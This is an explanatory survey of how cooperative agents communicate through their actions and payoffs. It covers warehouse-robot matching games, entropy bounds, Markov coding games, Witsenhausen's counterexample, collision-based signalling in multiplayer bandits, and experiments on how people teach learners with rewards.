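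A few changes turn the warehouse into such a game. The truck still comes north or south with equal probability, independently each morning, but the scout now has the timetable for all future mornings. Both robots set out at the same moment, so the follower cannot wait to see where the scout goes. They earn a point only if both reach the truck's bay. Each evening, both know where the truck was and where the other robot went. They can agree on a code before the scout receives the timetable, but after that they can communicate only through their moves.

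If the scout always drives to the truck, the follower learns nothing about the next morning, and the robots succeed half the time. *Endogenous vs. Exogenous Transmission of Information* (García-Gallego, Hernández-Rojas and Rodrigo-González, 2013) describes a simple improvement. On odd mornings the scout drives to the bay where the truck will be the next day. On even mornings the scout drives to the truck, and the follower goes to the bay the scout chose the day before. The robots always succeed on even mornings. On odd mornings they succeed only if the scout's signal matches that day's bay and the follower guesses right, which has probability 1/4. Their average success rate is 5/8.

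They can do better if the scout signals on mornings when the follower will be wrong anyway. *Online Matching Coins* (Finch, 2014) explains how to do this with blocks of three mornings. The scout tells the follower in advance which bay the truck will visit most often in the next block, and the follower goes there on all three mornings. Suppose the truck comes north, south and north. The follower drives north every time, so the robots are bound to fail on the second morning. The scout can therefore use its move that morning to announce the next block's majority bay without losing a success. The follower can tell which move was the announcement because the truck was not at the majority bay that morning.

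In a quarter of blocks, the truck visits the same bay three times, and no morning is free. The scout then makes its announcement on the third morning, when the robots succeed only if the announced bay is the right one. The overall success rate is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 2.5/3 = 17/24, or about 0.708. The follower knows less about each morning than it does on the even mornings of the simpler code, but the robots succeed more often because the scout gives up fewer successes to inform it.

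### The entropy constraint

Counting bits gives an upper limit for all such codes. The truck's locations on different mornings are independent, so the follower can learn about future locations only from the scout's moves. It learns something new from a move only to the extent that it could not have predicted that move from the truck's location and its own move. If the scout always drives to the truck, for example, the follower can predict the scout's move from the truck's location and learns nothing new from it. The most the scout can send is therefore the entropy of its move given the truck's location and the follower's move.

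The information the follower uses is the mutual information between its move and the truck's location. A follower that finds the right bay nine times in ten uses 0.53 bits each morning, however it obtained them. *A Survey on Entropy and Economic Behaviour* (Hellman and Peretz, 2020) presents a lemma by Neyman and Okada for a single message sent in advance. If the states are independent, the mutual information between state and action in a randomly chosen round is at most the information in the message divided by the number of rounds. To be right nine times in ten over a hundred mornings, the follower would need a message of at least 53 bits.

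In the warehouse, this information arrives a little at a time through the scout's moves, but the follower still cannot use more than it receives:

I(truck; follower's move) ≤ H(scout's move | truck, follower's move)

Both sides of the constraint depend on how often each combination of truck location, scout's move and follower's move occurs in the long run. Wittur (2018), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions*, explains that Neyman and colleagues proved that any strategies lead to frequencies that satisfy the constraint, and that for any frequencies that satisfy it, there are strategies that produce them.

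To find the highest possible success rate x, add the follower's remaining uncertainty about the truck to both sides. The left side becomes the truck's full one bit of uncertainty, and the right side becomes the uncertainty about the truck and the scout's move together, given the follower's move. For each move by the follower, there are four combinations of truck and scout. One is a success and the other three are failures. For a given success rate, the uncertainty is greatest when the three failures are equally likely, so the best possible rate satisfies

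H(x) + (1 − x) log₂ 3 = 1

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). García-Gallego and colleagues give the same equation for the limit, and Finch calculates the solution as about 0.8107. With a free message channel, the robots could succeed every time, so having to communicate through their moves costs them about 19 per cent of the possible points.

In the solution, each of the three kinds of failure occurs on about 6.3 per cent of mornings, so the follower reaches the right bay 87.4 per cent of the time. When the follower is going to be right, the scout deliberately goes to the wrong bay about 7 per cent of the time. The scout goes north or south equally often when the follower is going to be wrong, because its move can then carry a full bit without lowering the robots' chance of success. On average, the scout sends about 0.45 bits each morning, and the follower uses all of them.

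This limit applies to every pair of policies, including learned ones. It assumes that the truck's locations are independent, but in many learning environments, agents' actions affect later states and rewards. Wittur proves similar constraints for payoffs that depend on two consecutive rounds, including a model in which the state reacts to past actions, but proves only that players can achieve a more limited set of frequencies.

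The limit changes if each robot has something to tell the other. Suppose the truck is equally likely to be at any of four bays. The scout's timetable shows only whether it will be north or south, and the follower's shows only whether it will be east or west. Without signalling, the robots can succeed half the time by each going to the north-east bay when its own timetable shows north or east, and to the south-west bay otherwise. But a choice among four bays can carry two bits, so each robot can use one morning to tell the other what the other needs to know about the next two mornings. In the version Finch describes, this code gives a success rate of 0.6875, and the best codes approach about 0.734.

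García-Gallego and colleagues also tested whether people would find codes for the two-bay game. Students played 55 rounds in pairs, and one student in each pair knew the whole sequence. In the treatment without chat, 30 pairs played two sequences. Some informed players made deliberate mistakes, and some of their partners tried to read them. Five pairs did both on the first sequence and averaged 31.6 points, and five did both on the second and averaged 27.6. These were the highest averages for any combination of strategies, but the groups were small and the students had chosen their own strategies. Both averages were below the 34.4 points that the simple alternating code would earn on average. In another treatment, pairs could chat for three minutes before one player saw the sequence. They earned more, often by agreeing on how to use mistakes as signals.

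### Markov coding games

In the matching game, an agent has to give up reward to signal because each morning has only one right move. But many tasks can be done equally well in several ways, so an agent can inform its partner by which one it chooses. Sokota and colleagues study this in what they call Markov coding games. The sender receives a message unrelated to its task, then performs the task. The receiver sees the sender's whole trajectory (the sequence of states and actions) and guesses the message. Both agents receive the task reward, plus ζ points if the guess is right.

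Agents that learn separately face the joint exploration problem here too. In the example with rewards of 4, 3 and 0, if the sender first learns always to take the 4-point action, the agents can end up babbling, and they lose more when ζ is larger.

Sokota and colleagues' method, MEME, avoids this by learning the task and encoding the message in separate steps. It first trains a policy that earns a high reward while keeping its actions as varied as possible. A setting called the temperature determines how much reward the policy gives up for variety. MEME then uses the message to choose the sender's actions, without changing how often the sender takes each action overall.

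Suppose the trained policy takes the 4-point action with probability 0.7 and the 3-point action with probability 0.3, ignoring the useless third action. If the sender followed these probabilities regardless of the message, it would earn 3.7 points on average and tell the receiver nothing. Under MEME, it always takes the 4-point action for message A. For message B, it takes the 3-point action with probability 0.6 and the 4-point action otherwise. Since the messages are equally likely, the overall probabilities and the average reward stay the same, but a receiver that guesses A after the 4-point action and B after the 3-point action is right 80 per cent of the time. In a longer task, both agents update the probabilities of the messages after every action, and the sender chooses its next action to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

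Matching messages to actions in this way is called minimum entropy coupling, because it makes the pair of message and action as predictable as the fixed probabilities allow. Finding the best coupling is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, but a fast approximation gets within one bit of the optimum. For very large sets of messages, Sokota and colleagues split the message into parts and work on the most uncertain part at each step. This keeps the average reward unchanged but no longer guarantees that each action conveys as much as possible.

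Sokota and colleagues' first experiment used a 4 × 4 grid. The sender earned 1 point if it got from one corner to the opposite corner within eight steps. The shortest route takes six steps, and there are 20 such routes, so the sender has many ways to succeed. For comparison, they trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent as the sender and gave it a receiver that always made the best possible guess. Both methods did well with 8 or 32 possible messages. With 128, the comparison agent conveyed the right message only slightly more than half the time, while MEME stayed at or near the best possible result on both the task and the message.

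The larger experiments used Cartpole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the video game Pong. The messages were random black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels (256 bits) in Cartpole and 22 × 22 pixels (484 bits) in Pong. At suitable temperatures, the sender conveyed every pixel correctly and still earned the maximum reward. The trade-off appeared when Sokota and colleagues sometimes replaced the sender's action with a random one. In Cartpole, the reward stayed at its maximum but the images began to contain errors. In Pong, the images remained perfect but the sender began to lose, winning about 80 per cent of games when 5 per cent of actions were random. When half the actions were random, the method failed at both.

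So an agent can signal without losing reward in a task with many equally good trajectories. But these experiments also made signalling easier because the receiver knew the sender's underlying policy, saw every action and did not have to act until the end. In the matching game, the follower has to act while the information is still arriving, and a late signal cannot help with the morning it concerns.

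### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Control engineers met the same problem decades earlier, in systems where several controllers each see only part of the system. They knew that if a system is linear, its noise is normally distributed and the penalty grows with the square of the error, a single controller with perfect memory can do no better than a linear rule. Under such a rule, each action is a fixed multiple of an observation, plus perhaps a constant. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, showed that a linear rule is not always best when two controllers have different information.

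His problem can be pictured as two robots handling a pallet on a long track. The pusher knows exactly where the pallet is and can move it, but pushing uses energy. The fetcher then drives to where it thinks the pallet is, with only a blurry camera to guide it. Driving costs it nothing, but the robots pay for the distance by which it misses. If x is the pallet's original position, x₁ its position after the push and u the place where the fetcher stops, the total cost is

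k²(x₁ − x)² + (x₁ − u)²

where k² is the price of pushing. Suppose the original position varies around the middle of the track with a standard deviation of 10 metres, the camera's error has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and k² is 0.01. If the pusher leaves the pallet alone, the fetcher's errors cost about 0.99 on average. If the pusher always moves it to the middle, the fetcher never misses, but the pushing costs 1. The best combination of linear rules costs 0.99.

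In Witsenhausen's alternative, the pusher moves the pallet to the nearer of two marks, 10 metres either side of the middle. The fetcher then only has to work out which mark the pallet is at, and the camera is almost never wrong by as much as 10 metres. The average cost is about 0.404 for the pushing and almost nothing for the fetcher's errors, so the robots cut their total cost by more than half. By moving the pallet, the pusher both changes the fetcher's task and tells the fetcher how to carry it out.

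Rules with more than two marks do even better. Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists but could not identify it, and the problem remains unsolved, according to Surf Wiki's *Witsenhausen's counterexample*. His computer experiments suggested that very many pairs of rules cannot be improved by small adjustments, so a gradual search can stop far from the optimum.

His proofs also show why two learners could settle for the linear rules. As in the joint exploration problem, if both robots use the best linear pair, neither gains by changing its rule alone. The pusher has no reason to use the marks while the fetcher treats the camera image as an ordinary noisy measurement, and the fetcher has no reason to read the image differently while the pusher ignores the marks.

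A linear rule can still be optimal when one controller's action informs another. Bansal and Basar (1987), in *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, studied a family of problems that includes Witsenhausen's and proved that linear rules are optimal whenever the cost contains no product of the two controllers' decisions. Witsenhausen's problem has such a product because the fetcher has to match the position the pusher chose. The product would disappear if the fetcher only had to report where the pallet originally stood.

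### When can agents find the best policies?

The difficulty depends on the information structure, which specifies who knows what and when. In a classical structure, each agent knows everything that earlier agents knew when they acted. In a quasi-classical structure, this is required only when the earlier agent's action can affect what the later one observes. Any other structure is non-classical. Witsenhausen's problem is non-classical because the pusher's action changes what the fetcher sees, but the fetcher never learns the original position. The original warehouse is non-classical too, since the follower sees the scout's move but not its camera image.

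*Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) examines what this means for agents that have a common reward and also learn what to tell each other. The agents share some information automatically and can choose to share more at a cost. The paper shows that if the automatic sharing leaves the information structure non-classical, finding even a nearly optimal joint policy is computationally intractable in general. No efficient method can therefore be expected to work for all such problems, although the matching game has an exact limit and MEME gets good results in large coding games.

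For quasi-classical problems, Liu and colleagues give conditions under which any further sharing keeps the structure quasi-classical. Without these conditions, the problem can become intractable again. When the conditions hold, they can convert the problem into a form in which the probabilities of the hidden facts, given the shared information, do not depend on the agents' policies. For several examples, they prove that the computing time and the amount of experience needed are both quasi-polynomial, meaning they grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

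These conditions also remove much of what makes actions informative. If the follower automatically received the scout's camera image, it would learn nothing new about the truck from the scout's move. When beliefs do not depend on policies, agents cannot use a convention like the red hint in Hanabi that meant "play your newest card", because that meaning comes entirely from the policy. In Liu and colleagues' tractable problems, agents still have to learn which of their remaining private observations are worth the cost of sharing.

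## Can players' payoffs serve as a message channel?

In the warehouse, a robot penalized for sharing a bay could infer where the other robot had gone. Robots that know this can also cause such penalties on purpose, as a code. Their payoffs are then not quite a message channel in the strict sense, because sending some of the symbols reduces their reward. Researchers have worked out how much players can communicate this way in a problem called the multiplayer bandit.

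Suppose three robots each choose one of five bays in every round. Each bay has a fixed probability of holding a parcel, which the robots don't know, and a robot that finds a parcel earns a point. If two or more choose the same bay, they block one another and score zero. The goal is the highest total score, so the robots should end up at the three best bays, one at each. They cannot talk, and each sees only its own results. This problem is usually applied to radios looking for a free frequency, where two transmissions on the same frequency both fail.

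Regret here is how much less the players earn than they would have if they had chosen the best options from the start. They cannot avoid some regret, because they have to try the poor options to find out which ones are poor. If they could pool their results, they would need fewer tries.

### Sending bits by collision

In *SIC-MMAB*, Boursier and Perchet (2018) made the players collide deliberately, whereas most earlier designs were meant to avoid collisions. The players know the number of options K and the number of rounds T, but not the number of players M. They all start in the same round, and each can tell a collision from an ordinary zero reward.

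The robots first need ranks so that they can take turns. Each robot picks bays at random until it has one to itself, then stays there. After K log T rounds (70 for five bays and a million rounds), they are very probably all at different bays. They work out their ranks over the next 2K rounds. A robot at bay k waits for 2k rounds, then moves up one bay per round. Robots at low-numbered bays leave first and collide with those still waiting further up, so each pair collides exactly once. If the robots are at bays 1, 3 and 4, the one at bay 4 has two collisions while it waits, so it concludes that it ranks third. The one at bay 1 has two collisions after it starts moving, so it concludes that it ranks first of three.

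The robots then explore by cycling through the bays in the same order, each starting at a different one, so they never meet. In the p-th exploration phase, each robot tries every undecided bay 2ᵖ times.

Then the robots exchange results. Each robot has a home bay, determined by its rank. When the first robot sends to the second, the second waits at home. The first robot drives to the second's home bay to send a 1, in which case both receive a payoff of zero, and stays at its own home bay to send a 0. The third robot waits at its home bay until its turn.

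After two exploration phases, a robot has tried each bay 2 + 4 = 6 times, so three bits are enough to report how many parcels it found there. Suppose the first robot found five, which is 101 in binary, and the two home bays hold parcels with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6:

| Round | Bit | First robot goes to | Second robot observes | Expected points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | the second robot's bay | a collision | 1.4 |
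| 2 | 0 | its own bay | no collision | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | the second robot's bay | a collision | 1.4 |

The second robot adds 1 and 4 to get 5. By sending the message, the pair lost 2.8 of the 4.2 points they could have expected by staying at home. They would have lost no points by reporting zero parcels.

Every robot sends every other robot a report on each undecided bay. With five bays undecided, this takes 30 messages and 90 rounds, while the exploration phase before it lasted only 20 rounds. But each exploration phase is twice as long as the last, and messages grow by only one bit per phase. If all five bays were still undecided in the tenth phase, the robots would explore for 5,120 rounds and exchange messages for 330.

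After each exchange, all the robots have the same figures and draw the same conclusions. They drop a bay once enough others are clearly better. Once a bay is clearly among the best, they assign it to one robot, which stays there until the end.

### What the messages cost

Boursier and Perchet proved that the expected regret is at most

c₁ Σ min{log T / Δₖ, √(T log T)} + c₂ KM log T + c₃ KM³ log²(min{log T / Δ², T})

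The sum runs over all options outside the best M. Δₖ is the gap between option k's average payoff and that of the M-th best option, Δ is the smallest of these gaps, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants.

The sum is the reward lost to exploring. The players need about log T / Δₖ² tries between them to establish that option k is worse, and each try loses Δₖ, so the total loss from option k is about log T / Δₖ. The square root applies instead when the gap is tiny, because confusing two nearly equal options loses little reward.

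The middle term covers the reward lost while establishing ranks, because M players may earn nothing for about K log T rounds. The last term covers the reward lost while sending messages. Since exploration phases double in length, their number grows only like the logarithm of log T / Δ². Every message gets one bit longer with each phase, so the logarithm is squared.

As T grows, the last term becomes negligible beside the other two, but it may still dominate in practice, as Boursier and Perchet point out. With ten players, M³ is 1,000, while log T for a million rounds is about 14. In their simulations with six players and nine options, the earlier algorithm MCTopM seemed to do better when the gaps were large, but its regret grew faster as the gaps narrowed.

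### The mistake in the lower bounds

SIC-MMAB matched the centralised minimum regret for exploration up to a constant factor, even though it satisfied the conditions of two published proofs that had ruled out such a result. The proofs put the regret of players without a central controller at no less than about M Σ log T / Δₖ, which is M times the minimum for players under one controller. That bound seems plausible, since players who cannot share results must each test the bad options for themselves.

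Both proofs left out what players can learn from a collision. Liu and Zhao's 2010 proof assumed that players do best when they never collide. That would be true if collisions carried no useful information, but here players give up reward in one round by colliding and save many more rounds of testing later. Besson and Kaufmann's 2018 proof included a term for the information in collisions but wrongly set it to zero. The factor M does apply to players who ignore collisions, as Boursier and Perchet (2022) explain in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits*.

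Collisions can also replace messages when payoffs do not follow fixed averages. *Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) first gives two players who can talk a strategy that needs about K^(3/2)√T conversations on average. It then replaces the conversations with collisions, and regret still grows only in proportion to √T.

### When a zero is ambiguous

Some radios can detect that a transmission failed but not whether a collision caused it. In the warehouse, a robot that finds no parcel would not know whether the bay was empty or another robot had blocked it. It may therefore mistake a 0 for a 1 when the bay is empty. It never mistakes a 1 for a 0, because finding a parcel means that no other robot came.

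Repetition solves this problem but takes more rounds. If a bay holds a parcel with probability μ, a robot that is alone there finds nothing n times in a row with probability (1 − μ)ⁿ. About log T / μ rounds bring this probability below 1/T. With T = 1,000,000 rounds and μ = 0.1, one bit takes 139 rounds, and the number 5, which is three bits long, takes 417 rounds instead of three. The players also need to know a lower bound on μ in advance to tell how long to wait.

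Shi, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits with No Collision Information*, recognised this as the Z-channel, a standard problem in information theory in which errors occur in only one direction. A code can carry at most about 0.32 bits per round if a free bay is empty half the time, and about 0.055 if it is empty nine times in ten. In their algorithm, EC-SIC, players round their averages to a fixed length and send them in an error-correcting code to a leader instead of to everyone.

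The table compares it with Boursier and Perchet's algorithms. S stands for Σ log T / Δₖ, μ for the lowest average payoff, and E for how quickly the best code's error rate falls as the code gets longer. The table omits constant factors and smaller terms.

| Algorithm | What players see | What they send | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIC-MMAB | payoffs and collisions | total reward for each option | S + KM log T |
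| Adapted SIC-MMAB | payoffs only | the same totals, with each bit repeated | S + (KM³/μ) log T · log²(log T) |
| SIC-MMAB2 | payoffs only | which options are good or bad | M·S + (MK²/μ) log T |
| EC-SIC | payoffs only | rounded averages in a code | S + (M²K log(1/Δ)/E + MK/μ) log T |

With plain repetition, the messages eventually lose the players more reward than exploration does. SIC-MMAB2 reduces this loss by having players send only their conclusions, but they no longer pool their results, so the factor M returns. EC-SIC avoids both problems, though its players must know the gap Δ beforehand. According to Boursier and Perchet's survey, a 2022 algorithm by Huang and co-authors needs neither Δ nor a lower limit on payoffs. Its players first agree on one good option and send all their messages there, where an accidental run of zeros is less likely.

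A collision may also reduce the average payoff without making it zero, as when two radios share a frequency at a lower speed. A player can then mistake a 0 for a 1 or a 1 for a 0. Shi and Shen (2021), in *Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits with Collision-Dependent Reward Distributions*, show that error-correcting codes can handle this too, provided that every option's average payoff without a collision is higher than any option's average payoff with one.

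### Fewer messages, or none

Players who see collisions can manage with far fewer messages than SIC-MMAB uses. *An Optimal Algorithm for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* (Proutiere and Wang, 2019) presents DPE, in which only the first-ranked player explores. This leader keeps a list of the M options that look best and plays them in turn, but sometimes tries an option outside the list instead of the worst one on it. The other players rotate among the listed options and report nothing back.

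The leader sends a message only when the list changes. It collides with each follower once to announce the message, once during the next M rounds to show which entry to drop, and once during the following K rounds to name the replacement. With three players and five options, updating both followers takes 18 rounds and six collisions.

As the leader's estimates improve, the list stops changing, so the expected number of communication rounds is finite however long the game lasts. This number is larger when options are close together. For large T, the regret matches the centralised minimum, including the constant.

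Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke (2020), in *Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit*, asked what players can achieve with neither messages nor collisions. The players agree on a plan beforehand and then act only on their own payoffs. The difficulty appears even with two players, Alice and Bob, and three options. Their estimates always differ a little, so Alice may think that options 1 and 2 are the best pair while Bob thinks that 1 and 3 are. To be sure of avoiding each other, they must give option 1 to the same player in both pairs. The same reasoning applies to options 2 and 3, so every option needs a permanent owner. But one of the two players then owns two options, and the plan fails when those two are the best.

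The players can avoid this by sometimes accepting a worse pair of options. Suppose Alice takes option 1 and Bob takes 2 when those two look best, and Alice takes 2 and Bob takes 3 when 2 and 3 look best. If their estimates fall near the border between the two cases, Alice takes 1 and Bob takes 3, so neither can clash with the other even if the other follows one of the first two plans. This leaves option 2 unused, even though it is the best of the three.

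Bubeck and Budzinski (2020), in *Coordination without communication*, found a plan of this kind for two players and three options, and Bubeck and colleagues extended it to any number of each. The extended plan places the border zones at random, using public randomness such as the weather, so that the true averages seldom fall inside one. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, the players never collide. The players' expected regret is at most of order MK^(11/2)√(T log T).

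This bound holds however small the gaps are, so its growth with T is not directly comparable to that of the log T bounds, which get worse as the gaps narrow. Its dependence on K is a more serious weakness. With ten options, and taking the unstated constant as 1, the bound drops below the most the players could earn only after about three trillion rounds. So players can coordinate without informing one another at all, but the guarantee is of little use for games of ordinary length.

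### Designed codes and unsynchronised players

These players learn which options give high rewards, but their designers chose the code, deciding that a collision means 1 and who sends when. SIC-MMAB therefore shows how much information payoffs can carry, but not that learning agents would discover this use for them. Agents that had to find the code themselves would face the joint exploration problem. According to Boursier and Perchet's survey, players who each run a standard single-player bandit algorithm do well on average, but in some runs their regret appears to grow in proportion to T.

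The code also depends on a shared clock, because a player that is one round late reads the wrong bits. Boursier and Perchet consider it unrealistic that all radios start at the same moment, and they conclude that assuming synchronised players amounts to allowing communication. They argue that researchers should drop the assumption unless they mean to allow communication.

The same paper also offers an alternative, DYN-MMAB, for players who arrive at different times and see only their payoffs. Each player samples options at random until it can claim the best one still free, then stays there. Other players who keep trying that option get only zeros, and after enough in a row (about 150 for an option that pays half the time, in a game of a million rounds), they conclude that somebody has taken it. These zeros are a cue rather than a signal, and they carry much less information than a report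 of results would. The regret bound now grows with the inverse square of the gaps between the options' average payoffs.

### Selfish players

SIC-MMAB also assumes that everyone follows the protocol. A robot that cares only about its own parcels could report that the best bay is poor and keep it for itself. It could also change a 0 into a 1 by driving into a bay while two other robots are exchanging a message, and neither would know which robot had done it.

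*Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2020) presents protocols designed to withstand selfish players. Earlier work had dealt only with jammers, who try to harm the others even if this lowers their own reward. The two threats call for opposite responses, because players should abandon an option that a jammer is blocking, but doing so lets a selfish player pose as a jammer and get the best option to itself.

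The receiver repeats each message back so the sender can detect tampering. Suppose the first robot sends 101 and a third robot adds a collision in the middle, so the second robot receives 111. The second robot sends 111 back. The third robot can only add collisions, so it cannot change the middle 1 back to 0, and the first robot notices the difference.

Since nobody knows who interfered, the players then punish everyone for the rest of the game. Choosing bays at random would not always deter cheating. Suppose there are three players and five bays with average rewards of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. An honest player who shares the best three bays earns 0.4 per round. If the other two chose at random, a cheat who stayed at the best bay would be alone there 64 per cent of the time and earn 0.576. The punishers therefore choose good bays more often. If each goes to the best bay about 47 per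 cent of the time, the cheat earns at most about 0.256.

False reports need a different defence, because a lie can be transmitted without error. The players report to two leaders, who must agree. For each option, the leaders discard the highest and lowest reports and average the rest. The players also rotate among the best options, so no player gains by securing a particular rank.

With at least three players, all of whom see collisions and face the same average payoffs, the resulting algorithm (SIC-GT) keeps total regret logarithmic in T. A single player who deviates from it can gain at most an amount logarithmic in T, which is negligible beside a total reward that grows in proportion to T. This bound does not establish that the other players would still want to carry out the punishment, which also lowers their own reward. Boursier and Perchet leave such stronger requirements to future work.

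If options are worth different amounts to different players, a player can lie about its preferences. Boursier and Perchet prove that no strategy can then both approach the best total reward and prevent players from gaining in the long run by cheating.

The same is provably true for players who see only their payoffs, even when each option is worth the same to every player. Suppose a selfish robot stays at the best bay from the start. The others find nothing there, just as they would if the bay were always empty. Any strategy that works well when a bay is empty must soon stop visiting it, so the others leave the best bay to the selfish robot.

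## Does a reward given by another agent inform or only reinforce?

In the bandit protocols, a payoff of zero could stand for a 1 because the players had agreed on a code. Agents can also reward one another without a code, as people do when they praise a child or scold a dog. Such a reward can reinforce, making the recipient more likely to repeat what it just did. The recipient can also treat the reward as evidence about what the giver wants or knows.

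The informing and reinforcing effects of a reward can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the warehouse scout gives the follower a point after the follower drives to the north bay. A follower that learns only by reinforcement will drive north more often. A follower that treats the point as evidence has to infer why the scout gave it. If the scout rewards finding the truck, the point reveals where the truck was that morning but not where it will be the next, so the follower has no reason to change its habits. If the scout wants the south bay to itself, the point reveals a lasting preference, and the follower can expect more points for going north.

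### Feedback as reward and as evidence

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, asked which of the two effects people rely on when they teach. They began with mathematical models of two learners. The reward-maximising learner picks the action with the highest value of

f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

where f₀ is the teacher's feedback on the action itself, f₁ and f₂ are the feedback the learner can go on to earn, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later feedback count for less.

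The action-signalling learner assumes that the teacher has a target policy in mind and uses Bayes' rule to infer it. If the teacher praises it for turning left at a fork, it becomes more confident that left is correct, just as the follower became more confident about the truck's bay when it saw the scout drive north. The learner can learn from praise even if it places no value on it, as long as praise is more likely after a correct turn than after a wrong one.

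When a task involves a single choice, both learners end up doing what the teacher wants, but they can behave differently when it has several steps. Suppose a teacher wants a robot to follow a marked path to its charging dock. The teacher gives −1 whenever the robot leaves the path, +2 whenever it returns and +3 when it docks, which ends the lesson. The robot gains 1 point each time it leaves the path and comes straight back. With a discount rate of 0.9, repeating this forever is worth (−1 + 0.9 × 2) / (1 − 0.9²), or about 4.2 points. A reward maximiser one step from the dock will therefore leave the path instead of docking for 3 points.

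An action-signalling robot given the same feedback concludes that leaving the path was wrong and returning was right, so it stays on the path. Ho and colleagues use the term "positive reward cycle" for a loop of actions that earns more reward than it loses. A teacher who knows that the learner maximises reward can remove the cycle by giving only 1 point for returning or by taking away 2 for leaving. Limiting the length of the lesson may not help, because a reward-maximising robot can repeat the loop a few times and dock at the end.

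### How people rewarded virtual dogs

Ho and colleagues used these cycles to test how people teach with rewards. If people use rewards as incentives, they should avoid creating cycles or remove them once a learner exploits them. People who use rewards to label actions as right or wrong have no reason to do either.

Participants taught a virtual dog to cross a nine-tile grid, from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right, without entering a garden that covered four tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 dogs take a single step. They responded to each step on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. They also judged whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to no feedback.

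By these judgements, 36 of the 39 people had created at least one positive reward cycle. In one cycle, a dog took three steps along the path, then went through the garden and back to the start. People's feedback on its six steps added up to +1.20 on average, so a reward maximiser could have repeated the loop indefinitely and kept gaining reward. In a second group of 80 people, half could use only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, and half could use only words. Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in one half and 35 of the 40 in the other.

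Fifteen people in the first experiment labelled actions, rewarding correct steps and punishing wrong ones, but another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even a backward one. Neither of Ho and colleagues' accounts had predicted the second pattern. The researchers suggest that these teachers may have wanted to establish "stay on the path" before teaching the rest.

The next two experiments followed a single dog over several "days". The dog improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback it received, so a teacher using incentives could have phased out the rewards along the way. On one of the last two days, the dog walked the six-step loop. In the first experiment, after two perfect days, 37 people still gave it an average of +0.67 for the loop. In the second, after seven perfect days, 41 people gave it an average of +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. People had reduced their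 rewards, but even after seven perfect days they still rewarded the dog for ordinary steps along the path.

In the final experiments, the learners actually responded to feedback. Ho and colleagues ran three versions with 180 people each, using four reward-maximising algorithms and two action-signalling ones. Simulations had shown that a teacher using well-designed incentives could train all six. People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they were much better at getting the action-signalling learners into the house. The reward maximisers tended to walk back and forth collecting praise. People did not then cut the rewards for steps along the path, and in two versions they gave slightly more to some of the learners that were exploiting their feedback. The results were similar when the learner appeared as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

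### The students people teach best

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, inferred what people assume about learners from how well they teach different kinds of learner. If people teach one kind better than another, that kind is probably closer to what they assume.

The task used four tiles in a row with a door at the right-hand end. A dog started on the tile next to the door and had to learn to go right from every tile. This is hard to teach because a dog that goes straight to the door never visits the other tiles. The teacher has to lure the dog away from the door, then teach it to go back. Each of the 749 people in the analysis taught up to three dogs and had 40 steps for each.

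Most of the dogs used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each place. After each reward r, the learner updates its estimate to

(1 − α) × old estimate + α × (r + γ × best estimate at the next place)

The learning rate α was 0.9, and the discount rate γ varied. Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal teacher, who knows exactly how the learner works and can give rewards of any size, can teach all such learners equally fast. On this task it needs 11 steps on average. People could give only rewards between −1 and 1, and when they succeeded they took between 20 and 26 steps on average. Some of them had a live preview of how each possible reward would change the dog's estimates:

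| Learner | Success without preview | Success with preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 47.4% | 51.3% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 46.5% | 47.1% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 35.2% | 36.9% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 24.6% | 21.9% |
| Action-signalling, adds up feedback | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| Action-signalling, averages feedback | 26.3% | 26.7% |

People did best with the learner that cared only about the next reward. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect a student whose reactions they can predict and control from one moment to the next. The preview made successful lessons slightly shorter but did not significantly change how often people succeeded.

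The action-signalling learners did much worse here than Ho and colleagues' results would suggest, possibly because they were slow to adjust when the feedback changed. Suppose a teacher has punished a move three times with −1 and now rewards it with +1. The Q-learner with γ = 0 raises its estimate from about −1 to 0.8 and is ready to make the move. The action-signalling learner that adds up its feedback is still at −2, and the one that averages it is at −0.5. The action-signalling learners were also simpler than Ho and colleagues' Bayesian ones, since they did not compare whole policies that the teacher might have in mind.

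The results make the positive reward cycles harder to interpret. A learner with γ = 0 never accepts a punishment now for a larger reward later, so it would not exploit the −1 and +2 loop. Someone who expects such a learner can create cycles without meaning to communicate anything. Ho and colleagues' experiments are therefore strong evidence that people don't plan for a far-sighted reward maximiser, but weaker evidence that they expect the learner to reason about their intentions.

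### Reading the giver's intentions

Evidence from the recipient's side fits the communicative account better. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one. If punishment worked only as an incentive, a harmless one should be useless. The paper also reports that people sometimes prefer harmless punishments. Both findings concern what people expect punishment to do, which may differ from its actual effects.

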